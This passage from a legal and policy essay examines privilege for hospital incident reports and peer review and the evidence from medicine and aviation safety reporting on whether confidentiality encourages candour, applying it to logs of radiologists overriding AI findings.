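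An intermediate court agreed with the hospital, but the Supreme Court of Florida reversed in January 2017. It reasoned that adverse incident reports exist separately from the federal system because Florida law requires hospitals to create and keep them, and the state constitution lets patients see them. A hospital couldn't shield the reports by choosing where to file them. Since the reports weren't work product, the court saw no conflict between state and federal law.

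Lawyers at Holland & Knight (2017) wrote that the court had "sidestepped the Supremacy Clause", the constitutional rule that federal law prevails over state law. Their criticism is fair where the court relied on a patient's right to read a record. If such a right were enough, any state could cancel the federal privilege by granting access to everything. The court's other ground, a duty to keep the report, is stronger because it suggests that the report serves a purpose outside the federal system. In its petition to the US Supreme Court, Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida predicted that few providers would write critical analyses of themselves if a court could order their disclosure. Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected* reports that the justices declined to hear the case that October. Neither court examined whether Florida's hospitals had become less forthcoming since 2004.

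(Two of the Florida justices thought the court shouldn't have ruled at all, according to WUSF (2017), because the family and the hospital had already settled.)

### Where courts have drawn the lines since

In December 2025, the Supreme Court of Kentucky drew a narrower line in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*. Marietta Jones, a patient at Baptist Health Paducah, fell on the way to the bathroom and fractured her hip. Her illness had left her confused, so she remembered nothing, and her medical record didn't say where or how she fell. The hospital had an 8-page incident report from the same day and a 40-page root cause analysis, a later study of why she fell. The court gave Jones the report but withheld the whole analysis.

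The court found that the incident report was not privileged because the hospital had made it to track incidents, as a state regulation requires. The hospital's policy told nurses to file a report on any fall before the end of the shift. A hospital official swore that the report had gone to a patient safety organization, but that did not make it privileged. The court had reached the same conclusion about state-required information in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016). Kentucky's peer review statute didn't protect the report either, because a same-day account of a fall is not a retrospective review of anyone's competence.

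The federal privilege covers a protected document in full, including any facts it contains. In *Kitchen*, the trial judge had ordered the hospital to hand over the factual passages of the root cause analysis, and the higher courts overturned that order because of this rule. Lawyers often say that the law protects deliberation and discloses facts, but that summary is too simple. Jones could still get the facts by questioning witnesses or requesting other documents. For a patient with no memory of the event, success depends heavily on whether somebody wrote the facts down in a record the hospital had to keep.

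A Louisiana appeals court made a similar division in *In re Porche*, a wrongful death case. *The Peer Review Privilege* (Rodman and Schroer, 2026) reports that the court released personnel documents that contained otherwise discoverable facts and protected documents about the peer review committee's actions and thoughts.

Courts disagree about whether a hospital's internal analysis must leave the hospital to be privileged under the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (PSQIA). In *Boyle v. Main Line Health* (Pennsylvania Superior Court, 2025), the parents of a child injured at birth sought three safety documents. The hospital had to disclose one, for which it had claimed only a state privilege, because it failed to prove in time that the required committee had reviewed the event. The other two, an occurrence worksheet and a situation assessment, remained protected. Wilson Elser's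 *Pennsylvania Appellate Court Latest to Acknowledge PSQIA Privilege* (2025) explains that the hospital had sent only one of these two to its patient safety organization, but both recorded the hospital's deliberations, which the Act doesn't require a hospital to report.

The same court followed *Boyle* in *Griffin v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* in March 2026. Tiffany Griffin had lost a pregnancy at 18 weeks and asked for the remains to be cremated. A few days after she received the ashes, the hospital told her they were probably from her placenta. According to Barley Snyder's *Superior Court Embraces Breadth of Federal Patient Safety Privilege* (2026), the court protected three internal reports on the mix-up. It refused a state privilege for a fourth document, a form the hospital had sent to the state's patient safety authority, because the mistake hadn't involved clinical care and so wasn't reportable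 under state law.

New York's first appellate ruling on the federal Act, *Adams v. Bassett Healthcare Network* (2026), reached the opposite result. The provider also relied on the deliberations route, but the court ordered disclosure because the provider hadn't shown that a patient safety organization received and reviewed the reports. Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026) notes that this route contains no such requirement. Pennsylvania's reading fits the text of the Act better, but it also lets a hospital keep its records secret without doing the sharing that Congress meant the secrecy to encourage.

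A hospital can lose the privilege by sharing what its review found. In *Castillo v. Rex* (2025), hospital leaders in Tennessee met the widow of a man who had died after an emergency room assessed and discharged him. They told her some conclusions of an internal review without saying that the conversation was confidential. The state's supreme court held that the hospital had waived the privilege for what its leaders said at the meeting, but not for the underlying files. Baker Donelson's *"Open Discussion" of an "Adverse Patient Incident"* reports that legislators responded in 2026 by protecting good-faith conversations with families who first sign an acknowledgment of confidentiality. The change may make hospitals more willing to explain a death to the family, but the family can't use the explanation in court.

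The federal privilege is harder to lose. In a 2024 Nevada case about a premature baby's cardiac arrest, a trial judge ruled that Sunrise Hospital had waived it by letting witnesses testify on some protected topics. The state supreme court held that the privilege is absolute and that a hospital cannot waive it, according to Justia's summary of *Sunrise Hospital v. Eighth Judicial District Court*. The court sent the dispute back for the trial judge to decide whether the testimony would involve identifiable work product.

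New York's peer review privilege doesn't protect a defendant's own statements. The family of a man who died after a head injury sued a hospital there and asked for the minutes of a committee that had discussed the case with two of his doctors. The hospital had tried to be discreet by leaving speakers' names out of the minutes, so it couldn't show which comments came from people other than the defendants and had to hand over all of them. Freeman reports in *Peer Review Protection Varies by State — and Could Be in Jeopardy* that the whole multihospital system then limited its quality conferences to theoretical cases.

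That is the clearest sign in these disputes that disclosure can end an honest discussion. But the decision was made by an institution worried about liability, and its doctors might have chosen differently. Vikas Mehta, a surgeon who co-wrote a report on the case, called the change an overreaction.

### A log of AI overrides, entry by entry

These rulings concern falls, births and committee minutes, so applying them to a log of AI overrides is reasoning by analogy. Suppose the radiologist who rejected a clot that the AI had marked on a chest scan was wrong, and the patient died.

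| Entry | Could the family's lawyer get it? | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection in the chart | Almost certainly | Very little |
| Automatic audit trail | Probably | A separate log that exists only for safety reporting |
| Typed reason | It depends on where and why the radiologist wrote it | A state rule that requires the report |
| Committee's later discussion | Probably not | Poor paperwork, sharing under state law, a federal lawsuit |

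The rejection in the chart is the easiest case. The federal Act and the District of Columbia's statute both exclude medical records, and the IHE format stores the rejection with the patient's scan, which makes it look like an original patient record. Corcoran's point about relevance doesn't help the hospital either, because the radiologist rejected the finding while making the diagnosis, so the rejection is part of the care that the family is suing over.

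An audit trail is the software's automatic record of who opened what and when. Like the incident report in *Kitchen*, it is made at the time of the event and doesn't evaluate anyone. Federal security rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic health information, which would weaken a claim that the record is voluntary. Those rules may not cover every detail that an AI company logs, such as how long a cursor hovered over an alert, but a hospital would still have to explain why data that the software collects on every scan belongs to its patient safety evaluation system.

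A hospital might set up a second log and send it only to its patient safety organization. The Act protects "any data" that a hospital assembles for that purpose, so the second log could qualify if no law required it. But this wouldn't hide much, because the AI company's ordinary log would still exist separately and a lawyer could ask for that instead. The ordinary log would also show how long a colleague who accepted the AI's finding on another scan had kept the images open. If courts treat audit trails as the analogy suggests, that log would be one of the hardest records to keep secret, and it is also the record most likely to reveal that someone accepted the AI's findings without properly checking them.

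The typed reason is difficult to classify. A radiologist who writes "motion artifact, not a clot" in the radiology report has added it to the chart. The same words typed into a pop-up box when the radiologist rejects the AI's finding look like an immediate description of events, which *Kitchen* would probably leave open to discovery. New York's exception could also apply if the radiologist becomes a defendant, since the comment is the defendant's own statement. Plaintiffs do look for notes like this, as in *Laws v. Georgetown University Hospital*, where they sought a memorandum that an obstetrician had sent to the head of anesthesiology about the complications of a delivery.

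A separate safety report, which the radiologist writes for the evaluation system and the hospital forwards to its patient safety organization, has the best chance of protection. Even that report might not be privileged if the state requires hospitals to track such events. Kentucky's regulation mentions transfusion reactions, drug reactions and medication errors, and the court in *Kitchen* read it to cover incidents in general. That reading could include a clot that an AI system missed. Regulators who require hospitals to report AI errors may therefore remove the privilege from those reports. Unless a statute provided for both, they would have to choose between requiring reports and keeping them confidential.

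State peer review laws may also fail to protect comments about software. Kentucky's law protects reviews of the competence of "other health care personnel", and an AI system is not personnel. A committee is doing ordinary peer review when it asks whether the radiologist was right to reject the software's finding of a clot, but it may not be when it asks whether the software misses too many clots. The federal Act fits the second question better because it covers information that could improve safety, whether a person or a machine made the error.

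The committee's discussion is the entry the hospital can best protect, but only with the right documentation. *Boyle* suggests that the hospital should be able to prove with sworn statements that it belonged to a patient safety organization and held the discussion within its evaluation system. After *Adams*, a New York hospital would be wise to send the analysis to that organization as well. It should also record who said what, because it could lose the state privilege if the minutes don't identify the speakers.

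The AI's developer is among those who most need to hear the committee's conclusions, but sharing them is risky under state law. Lawyers advise committees not to share their discussions with outsiders because a court may treat that as a waiver of the privilege. The federal Act offers safer ways to pass on the conclusions. A hospital could send the developer a version that identifies nobody, or report the problem to the Food and Drug Administration if the agency regulates the product. The report would normally stay privileged. The version sent to the developer would lose its protection once disclosed, so a plaintiff might obtain it, but the committee's original file would still be privileged.

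Now suppose the hospital dismisses the radiologist for overriding the AI too often, and the radiologist sues for racial discrimination. The radiologist would want to know how often colleagues overrode it and what happened to them, much as Virmani wanted the files on other doctors. A federal court following *Virmani* would not let the hospital rely on a state peer review privilege. The federal work product privilege could be different, because Congress created it after *Virmani* and listed no exception for discrimination suits. If the comparison of override rates existed only in a protected committee report, the radiologist might never see it, but could still ask for the audit trails and recalculate the rates.

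## Whether legal protection made hospitals report and discipline more

Legislatures protected peer review because they expected it to make doctors judge one another more frankly, but courts can enforce that protection without learning whether it does. Researchers can test this roughly by comparing states, because some protect peer review much more strongly than others, and by studying Florida, which opened many of its records in 2004. They can't count frank remarks in closed meetings, so they have mainly counted hospitals' error reports and disciplined doctors.

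### More reports can mean more errors or more candor

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that across eight hospital units, detected drug error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. Edmondson had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors. Edmondson's explanation was that the detected rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness may matter more.

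According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), a nurse who had made a mistake in one of the punitive units recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers in the more open units talked to staff about their own mistakes. The sample was only eight units, and a unit could have both a popular manager and a real problem with drug errors. But the study is still a good reason not to treat a unit's error count as proof of how safe or dangerous it is.

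It also suggests a limit on what a privilege can do. Edmondson told the magazine that these differences appear between wards of the same hospital, in groups of perhaps four to 20 people, and have a lot to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. Two wards in one hospital work under the same state law, so the law can't explain why one reports more. A privilege keeps a report from a plaintiff's lawyer, but the nurse in the punitive unit was afraid of someone inside the hospital.

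National counts have the same problem. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, which covers 1991 to 2025, warns that voluntary reports of serious incidents reflect reporting culture. These reports also lack a denominator, because nobody records how many procedures could have gone wrong.

### Comparing the states

The 1986 federal Act that gave peer reviewers immunity also requires a hospital to tell the National Practitioner Data Bank whenever it restricts a doctor's permission to practice there for more than 30 days because of competence or conduct. Other hospitals must consult the Data Bank before they take that doctor on. If legal protection makes colleagues more willing to judge one another, hospitals in states with strong protection should discipline more doctors and file more reports.

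*State Medical Peer Review* (Scheutzow, 1999) tested whether legal protection for peer review made hospitals report and discipline more. The study graded every state on four kinds of law: immunity for reviewers, privilege in court, confidentiality outside court, and penalties for hospitals that fail to report discipline to state authorities. It compared hospitals' Data Bank reports over five years, adjusting for differences between hospitals. The University of Washington ran the statistics under a federal contract that kept each hospital's identity secret, so Scheutzow worked from summary figures.

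The protections did not work as legislators had hoped. According to the summary in *Hospital Quality Improvement* (Benson, Benson and Stein, 2016), states with stronger immunity and privilege had fewer reports, and confidentiality laws made no difference. Only strong penalties for failing to report were associated with more reports. Levine and Wolfe state in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a 2009 report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that hospitals in strong-penalty states were 40% more likely to have reported at least one action than hospitals in states with no penalty. For 100 typical medium-sized urban nonprofit hospitals, that meant a total of 11 more reports over five years.

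This is the most direct statistical test of the privilege, and it does not support the idea that more protection produces more discipline. But the comparison has serious weaknesses, so it does not show that protection reduces discipline either.

One limitation is that few states were at the extremes. Only California, New Jersey and West Virginia had fines of $5,000 or more. Scheutzow classed only three states as having no privilege, including New Jersey and West Virginia. Hospitals in those two states faced a heavy fine and had no privilege, so it is hard to tell which mattered there. Only California had both a heavy fine and a privilege.

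No state was without protection, because the federal immunity applied everywhere as a minimum. The study therefore compared hospitals that had some immunity with hospitals that had more, and it can't show what would happen if reviewers had none. Cause and effect may also run the other way, if legislators passed the strongest protections in states where doctors were already the most reluctant to discipline one another.

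Even the finding about penalties has little to do with candor. Scheutzow suggests two explanations for it. Hospitals may have been disciplining doctors all along and started reporting it only when they faced a fine. Alternatively, the reporting rules may have been ambiguous, and hospitals facing a fine read them cautiously. Both explanations concern what hospitals reported after a committee had made its decision, so neither requires that anyone spoke more openly in the meeting.

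### What a count of disciplined doctors leaves out

The hospitals in the study reported 3,328 disciplinary actions. Nearly all the reports gave a duration, and 81.5% of those actions were permanent or indefinite. Only about 10% lasted between 31 days and six months. The Data Bank therefore mostly records the end of a doctor's career at a hospital. It doesn't count cases where a committee bluntly tells a surgeon that a technique is out of date and arranges training.

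Suppose doctors at a hospital raise 40 concerns about colleagues in a year, and two of them end in reportable sanctions. A new privilege encourages doctors to speak up, and the number of concerns doubles to 80. Because the concerns now arrive earlier, the hospital can settle all but one with training or supervision. Its reports to the Data Bank fall from two to one even though its doctors have become more candid.

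Scheutzow conceded that the best peer review might catch problems early enough to make discipline unnecessary, but still assumed that more review would lead to more reports, because hospitals seemed to be doing so little of it. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital that has reported nobody in 15 years, but weaker when comparing two hospitals that both take review seriously.

Moore, Pichert and colleagues argue more broadly in *Rethinking Peer Review* (2006) that legal scholars learn about peer review from lawsuits, which are unusual cases, and so miss the routine meetings that most participants take seriously. Most of them worked at Vanderbilt's medical school, and their evidence for this claim is largely their own experience. They agree with the critics that peer review often fails to identify problem doctors, but they blame unreliable methods more than bad motives.

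Some evidence supports that diagnosis. Scheutzow cites a 1992 review by Ronald Goldman, which found that doctors assessing the quality of care agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. If that is typical, even a completely candid committee could discipline the wrong people.

### Half the hospitals had reported nobody

By the end of 2007, after 17 years of the Data Bank, 2,845 of the 5,823 registered hospitals (49%) had never reported a single doctor. According to Levine and Wolfe, the federal government had predicted 5,000 hospital reports a year and the American Medical Association 10,000, but the actual average was 650. The annual figure fell from a high of 830 in 1991 to a low of 532 in 2006. Gothamist's *She felt ‘like a human septic tank.’* (2023) cites federal figures showing that about 45% of hospitals had still never reported a doctor.

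The forecasts may have been wrong. A small rural hospital can also go many years without good reason to suspend anyone. Three-quarters of South Dakota's hospitals had never reported a doctor, compared with about a quarter of Connecticut's. But small size doesn't easily explain why 48% of Massachusetts's 110 hospitals had reported nobody. In New York, the Harvard Medical Practice Study estimated that negligent care injured 27,179 hospital patients in a single year and that 6,895 of them died. Most negligent injuries don't call for a suspension. Still, 68 of New York's 239 hospitals had not reported a single doctor since 1990, and it is hard to believe that none of them had reason to.

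A federally funded survey of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest gives some idea of how hospitals stay off the list. Since the Data Bank opened, a fifth of them had made more use of measures that don't trigger a report:

- 13% did more monitoring of doctors.
- 12% required further education instead of restricting a doctor's practice.
- 7% had doctors resign or give up their permission to practice voluntarily.
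- 5% imposed penalties shorter than 31 days.

Levine and Wolfe treat all of these as ways to avoid reporting. The resignations and the 30-day suspensions look like evasion, but a hospital would choose monitoring and education if it wanted staff to discuss mistakes without fear. Either kind of change could reduce the number of Data Bank reports, so we can't tell them apart from the count alone.

Gothamist describes a clearer case of evasion. In 2005 the medical director of Craig General, a small hospital in Vinita, Oklahoma, kept a private file in a desk drawer about an obstetrician-gynecologist on the staff. It flagged at least eight patients. The director warned the doctor that he might lose the right to perform one kind of hysterectomy if there was another bladder injury. About a month later, the doctor operated on a woman who later developed life-threatening infections. The director then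 wrote to the doctor to confirm that he would stop doing these operations there, "the privilege of which you have voluntarily denied yourself".

The hospital did not have to report the restriction because it was described as voluntary, or the inquiry because the director had called it informal. The doctor resigned within months. According to a lawyer's account in court documents, the hospital agreed to tell anyone who asked for a reference that he had left in good standing.

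Somebody at Craig General had looked at the cases, seen a pattern and candidly told the doctor so, without a confidential reporting system. But Craig General kept the information to itself, so the next hospital could not use it. If a radiology department responded to a run of justified rejections of an AI's output by raising the problem privately with the vendor, other hospitals that use the product would be just as badly served.

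Hospitals that fail to report have had little reason to worry about getting caught. One that does so persistently can lose its federal immunity for three years, but by November 2008 the government had never imposed that penalty. Registered organizations must attest every two years to whether they have reported as required, according to the Data Bank's own newsletter, NPDB (2025), but this relies on hospitals to check themselves. Even among federal hospitals, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found five veterans' facilities that had never started the process of deciding whether to report seven health care providers.

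In 2002 a government contractor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, asked a selection of hospitals and health plans to open their peer review records so that it could compare them with the Data Bank. It offered them amnesty for any violations it found, but they refused, and it abandoned the study. They may have distrusted the offer, or feared that the records would reach plaintiffs' lawyers, whose lawsuits a government amnesty would not prevent.

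### Too lenient and too severe at once

Benson and colleagues think the legal protections are to blame. Reviewers usually work at the same hospital as the doctor under review. In one survey, 87% of hospitals used outside reviewers for less than 1% of cases. Some reviewers have a reason to be lenient because they depend on the doctor for referrals or for cover on nights and weekends, while others compete with the doctor for patients or have quarreled with them, and so have a reason to be harsh. Benson and colleagues argue that secrecy hides both motives and that immunity makes reviewers unlikely to face consequences for acting on them.

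They regard undue leniency as more insidious than undue harshness. A doctor whom a committee punishes unfairly knows about it and can complain, but when a committee wrongly clears a doctor, the patients with reason to object may never learn that it met.

Benson and colleagues' main example of leniency is Redding Medical Center in California, where two heart specialists performed unnecessary procedures on hundreds of patients, some of whom died. The hospital made a lot of money from the procedures, and its administrators helped block peer review. The scheme ended only after a whistleblower complained and the FBI raided the hospital in October 2002. Benson and colleagues argue that it would have been hard to get away with if peer review had been public.

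Secrecy is not a very good explanation for what happened at Redding, though publicity might well have helped. Other doctors there had raised alarms, so silence among colleagues wasn't the main obstacle. The law didn't keep the authorities from learning of the problems either. Levine and Wolfe report that a state inspection in June 1999 found that the hospital wasn't regularly reviewing its heart surgery cases. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, found the same deficiencies but still accredited Redding for three more years. California also had one of the country's heaviest fines for failing to report discipline, but it had no effect here because there was no discipline to report.

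As an example of undue severity, Benson and colleagues cite a lawsuit that influenced the 1986 Act. Timothy Patrick, a doctor in Astoria, Oregon, left a medical practice there and set up a competing one. His former colleagues started peer review proceedings against him at the town's hospital. Patrick resigned before the hospital could remove him, then sued under antitrust law and won triple damages. Congress took the case as a warning that lawsuits would frighten reviewers away, and gave them immunity, though not for reviews conducted by direct competitors. The case could also be read as a warning that competitors will abuse peer review if they can.

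Benson and colleagues cite press accounts of hospitals that used peer review, or the threat of it, against doctors who had complained about poor care. A law that protects peer review committees from lawsuits also protects committees that retaliate. Doctors who know this may keep their criticism to themselves, which is the opposite of what Congress wanted. An overseer who objects to an AI system could be in the same position if the people who receive the objection also chose the system, and nobody outside can see how they handle the objection.

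It is unclear how often any of this happens. By 2011 disciplined doctors had overcome the federal immunity in only 17 of 133 court challenges. The immunity may be too strong, or most of the challenges may have been weak. Benson and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals often don't reply to public accusations of unfair review, and that secrecy makes it impossible to prove how often review is too lenient.

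Their theory also predicts less reporting in states with stronger confidentiality laws, but the University of Washington figures don't show this. They answer that secrecy is already so strong everywhere that differences between state laws no longer matter. That may be true, but if so, comparing states can't show what effect secrecy has, including whether it does harm.

Benson and colleagues propose abolishing immunity, privilege and confidentiality together. An injured patient could then sue a hospital for being too lenient with a doctor, and the doctor could sue it for being too harsh, so the hospital's safest course would be to get the decision right. Hospitals would probably hire more outside reviewers, whose verdicts are easier to defend. Benson and colleagues accept that doctors would be less willing to review their peers, and count that as an advantage.

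Outside review makes sense for deciding whether to dismiss someone, where fairness matters most and an outside opinion is worth a few thousand dollars. It is much less suited to everyday learning, because an outside reviewer sees only the cases a hospital sends, and colleagues are the ones who know which cases to send.

Hospitals often use the same process to learn from mistakes and to discipline doctors. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* explains that accredited hospitals must continuously evaluate each doctor's performance and may use peer review to do it. The results can inform decisions to limit or revoke the doctor's right to practice there. A radiologist who points out a colleague's missed finding so that the department can learn from it may therefore be adding to a disciplinary file. That gives the colleague a reason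 to resent the report and the radiologist a reason not to make another. Keeping the file out of court does not change this. A log of AI overrides would create the same problem if a hospital used it both to find faults in the software and to rank its radiologists.

### Whether Florida's amendment silenced doctors

Comparing states is a weak test because they differ in many ways. A better test would be to remove protection in one place and see what changes. Florida came close to this in November 2004, when voters gave patients access to records of adverse medical incidents.

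Barach (2005), then associate dean for patient safety at the University of Miami's medical school, described serious harm about a year after the vote in *The Unintended Consequences of Florida Medical Liability Legislation*. According to Barach, reporting of events "started to decline". Hospitals had stopped holding morbidity and mortality conferences (regular meetings where doctors review deaths and complications) or had sanitized them, and many presenters now used fictitious data. Many organizations told doctors and nurses not to discuss an adverse event among themselves unless a lawyer was present, and not to write down anything that could be used in a lawsuit. Many teaching hospitals restricted students from attending meetings about such cases.

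If accurate, this is strong evidence that disclosure can do real damage. Something similar happened in New York, where a hospital system limited its conferences to theoretical cases after a court ordered it to hand over minutes. But Barach gives no numbers for the decline in reports, calls the evidence about conferences anecdotal, and makes no comparison with another state. Barach also strongly opposed the amendment and worked at a university that had spent more than $40 million on malpractice premiums and payouts in 2004.

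The timing makes it hard to know what caused the silence. On the same day, Florida's voters approved another amendment, under which a doctor with three malpractice findings would lose their license. A doctor who already had two would have had good reason to stop writing things down, even if the records had stayed confidential. Malpractice premiums were also rising sharply, to as much as $250,000 a year for neurosurgeons and obstetricians. And in 2005 nobody yet knew how far the new right of access went. Moore and colleagues, writing the following spring, found Florida's appeal courts split over whether it covered records that already existed. Some of what Barach saw may have been a reaction to that uncertainty, which would fade as the courts settled the rules.

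In Barach's account of Florida, much of the silence also came from hospitals instructing staff not to speak, whereas defenders of the privilege usually picture a doctor who is afraid to. Even a doctor who felt a strong duty to discuss errors openly would have faced the same instruction. The judges in *Virmani* were counting on professional conscience to keep discussion going, but it may not be enough when the employer is the one at risk.

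Hospitals could also protect people who reported errors without relying on the law. The National Academies' *To Err Is Human* (2000) had recommended considering practical safeguards, such as accepting anonymous reports or removing names after a report arrives, alongside legal ones. It judged that these practical safeguards give only partial protection. A Florida hospital could have used them to keep receiving reports after 2004, though it could not have asked an anonymous reporter follow-up questions.

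There appears to be no controlled study of the amendment's effect on reporting. Florida requires hospitals to report serious adverse incidents to the state, so a study could start with annual totals from before and after 2004. Those totals wouldn't be enough on their own, because a 2004 law had also set up a voluntary program for reporting near misses and required hospitals to tell patients about serious harm. Either change could have affected how staff reported. A convincing study would compare Florida with similar states and use an independent measure of harm, such as a review of patients' charts. If the charts showed as much harm as before while reports fell in Florida alone, that would be good evidence that people had stopped reporting.

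Reporting didn't stop altogether. Staff at the Jacksonville hospital that Marie Charles's family sued still filed occurrence reports. But the hospital believed federal law shielded its reporting system, so those reports don't show what staff would have written if they had expected patients to read them.

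## Natural experiments outside medicine: pilots, central bankers and umpires

In a natural experiment, researchers compare how people behave before and after someone changes a rule for reasons unrelated to the research. Florida's 2004 vote allowed such a comparison, but researchers seem not to have made it.

Aviation regulators, central bankers and tennis authorities have all changed who sees a record of somebody's judgment, or what happens to the person who made it. Most of the people affected weren't checking a machine's work, so the cases are only indirect evidence about overseeing AI. The cases also differ in what changed, which matters because in the small model of checking and speaking, overseers started looking for errors when the penalty for objecting was lowered, but stopped looking when nobody could trace a missed error to them.

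| Change | Who could read the record | Punishment | Chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968: immunity for near misses in the air | The regulator, and the public unless the reporter objected | Waived for everyone involved | About the same |
| 1976: NASA receives pilots' reports | NASA instead of the regulator | Already waived in most cases | About the same |
| 1979: narrower waiver for pilots | No change | Waived only for the person who reports | About the same |
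| 1993: Federal Reserve transcripts | Everyone, after a delay | No formal penalty | Much higher |
| 2006: video review in tennis | Everyone in the stadium, at once | No formal penalty at first | Higher |

### Near misses, with and without immunity

In the 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control and also punishes pilots who break its rules, knew that many near collisions went unreported. In a circular for pilots, *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), it blamed fear of enforcement. From January 1968 it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near miss, even if the report revealed a violation. The FAA first planned to keep this promise for a year, then extended it. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) announced that the immunity had ended on December 31, 1971, although the agency still wanted the reports.

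Supporters of immunity often cite what happened next. According to Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the agency abandoned the program because it was receiving so little useful information. Eisenbraun relied on a congressional hearing at which aviation groups were defending a later grant of immunity. The account gives no numbers, and at least its date is wrong, since FAA circulars show that the immunity lasted four years.

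Around the start of 1970, estimates put reported near-collisions at more than 2,000 a year. In 1980 pilots reported 568 to the FAA, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2012). This drop is consistent with pilots reporting less after they lost immunity. But the 1980 figure comes eight years after the immunity ended, when pilots could report to NASA instead, and the two figures may not count the same thing.

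The FAA was also losing reports that people had filed. After it fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers in 1981 for striking, it often cited a falling number of near-miss reports as evidence that flying was still safe. Moore (1987) recounts in *Aviation Safety* that a consumer group obtained raw field reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found many that had never reached the database. The FAA then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589. Near misses had been rising since the strike. A hospital that chose an AI system and also counts the objections to it has a similar reason not to look hard for missing ones.

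Even a complete count of near misses is a poor measure of danger. Pilots reported 758 near misses in 1985, but there were 24 midair collisions that year, the second-lowest total in 20 years. Moore explains that the FAA accepted any encounter that a pilot considered a near miss, whatever the distance. The count had fallen to 138 by 2005, but it is ambiguous in the same way as a hospital ward's error count.

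Britain had a chance to run a cleaner test of whether discipline deters reporting. In May 1971 Norman Tebbit, a member of Parliament, asked the government to suspend discipline for a trial period for anyone who reported an "air miss". The minister, Anthony Grant, refused, saying there was no evidence that discipline deterred pilots from reporting, according to Hansard (1971), the record of parliamentary debates. Tebbit replied that air traffic controllers said it deterred them.

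### A receiver with no power to punish

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. The FAA responded the next spring with a program for reporting safety incidents of all kinds. The program offered a limited waiver of discipline, but most aviation organizations opposed it. Many of them believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data in the earlier near-miss study. The agency therefore asked NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976.

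*The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes how ASRS worked when the paper's author, Reynard, was its director. A lawyer with aviation experience read each report as it arrived. ASRS sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the reporter's name attached, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. Everything else went to an analyst, usually a specialist in air traffic control or flying, who could phone the reporter with questions. The analyst then cut off the strip with the reporter's name, mailed it back as proof of filing, and removed the names of people and companies from the text.

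ASRS is therefore confidential rather than anonymous, so its staff could ask reporters questions. According to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports needed a phone call, and analysts reached roughly 70% of those reporters.

The system could also find a fault without blaming anyone. One dark night, a controller cleared a pilot near Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. This was the second report of the problem, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

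However, the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database to win over the aviation organizations. A reporting system for AI could not make that concession, because if it removed the software's name and version along with the radiologist's name, nobody would know which product to fix.

The number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. Eisenbraun treats the jump as apparent confirmation that immunity was critical, but the FAA had already offered a waiver in 1975, and few people used it. The biggest change in 1976 was that reports went to NASA instead of the FAA. The jump is therefore better evidence for the importance of confidentiality than for that of immunity, and it is probably the best evidence for confidentiality in the history of aviation reporting. It isn't conclusive, because the pilots' and controllers' organizations also started recommending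 the program to their members in 1976, which could have raised the number of reports by itself.

Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months. More than 99% of the 1,407 reports relevant to safety included the reporter's name. That seems to show great trust in a three-month-old government office, but reporters also had a practical reason to give their names, because the strip returned to them proved they had filed.

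A comparison of reports to NASA and to the FAA suggests the same conclusion. Time's *NASA advises pilots* reports that NASA collected 2,856 confidential reports of near midair collisions from pilots between July 1976 and November 1978. That is nearly 1,200 a year, about twice as many as the FAA received through its own channel in 1980. But the waiver applied only to reports sent to NASA, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a trusted receiver from the effect of protection against punishment. Some near misses may also have produced several reports.

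### What happened when the waiver shrank

Reynard distinguished two kinds of immunity. "Use immunity" stops the FAA from using a pilot's report as evidence against the pilot. "Transactional immunity" waives the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. Reynard thought a reporting system might work without transactional immunity but could not work without use immunity.

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the broader protection in the original rules, under which one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident. Bond said that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had been unable to take another 116 because of the immunity. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also said that the FAA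 learned almost nothing new from the reports.

If Bond's figures are right, immunity blocked about a quarter of the cases that the FAA might otherwise have completed, which is a real drawback. John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the agency, replied that about 28% of the lost cases were lost because of a deadline, not immunity itself. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported an incident, and in those cases it had missed the deadline or couldn't meet it.

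ASRS staff looked at about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. Most of the people under investigation, then, had not used the system to protect themselves. Some may not have known that they had broken a rule, and many people outside professional aviation hadn't heard of ASRS.

The two sides compromised. From July 1979 the waiver covered only the person who filed the report, and that person had to prove they had mailed it within 10 days. The violation also had to be inadvertent, and the person needed a clean record, which the rules later defined as five years without a violation. The FAA could still record the violation but would not impose a fine or suspension. The magazine Flying gives essentially the same terms and adds that pilots may file as often as they like.

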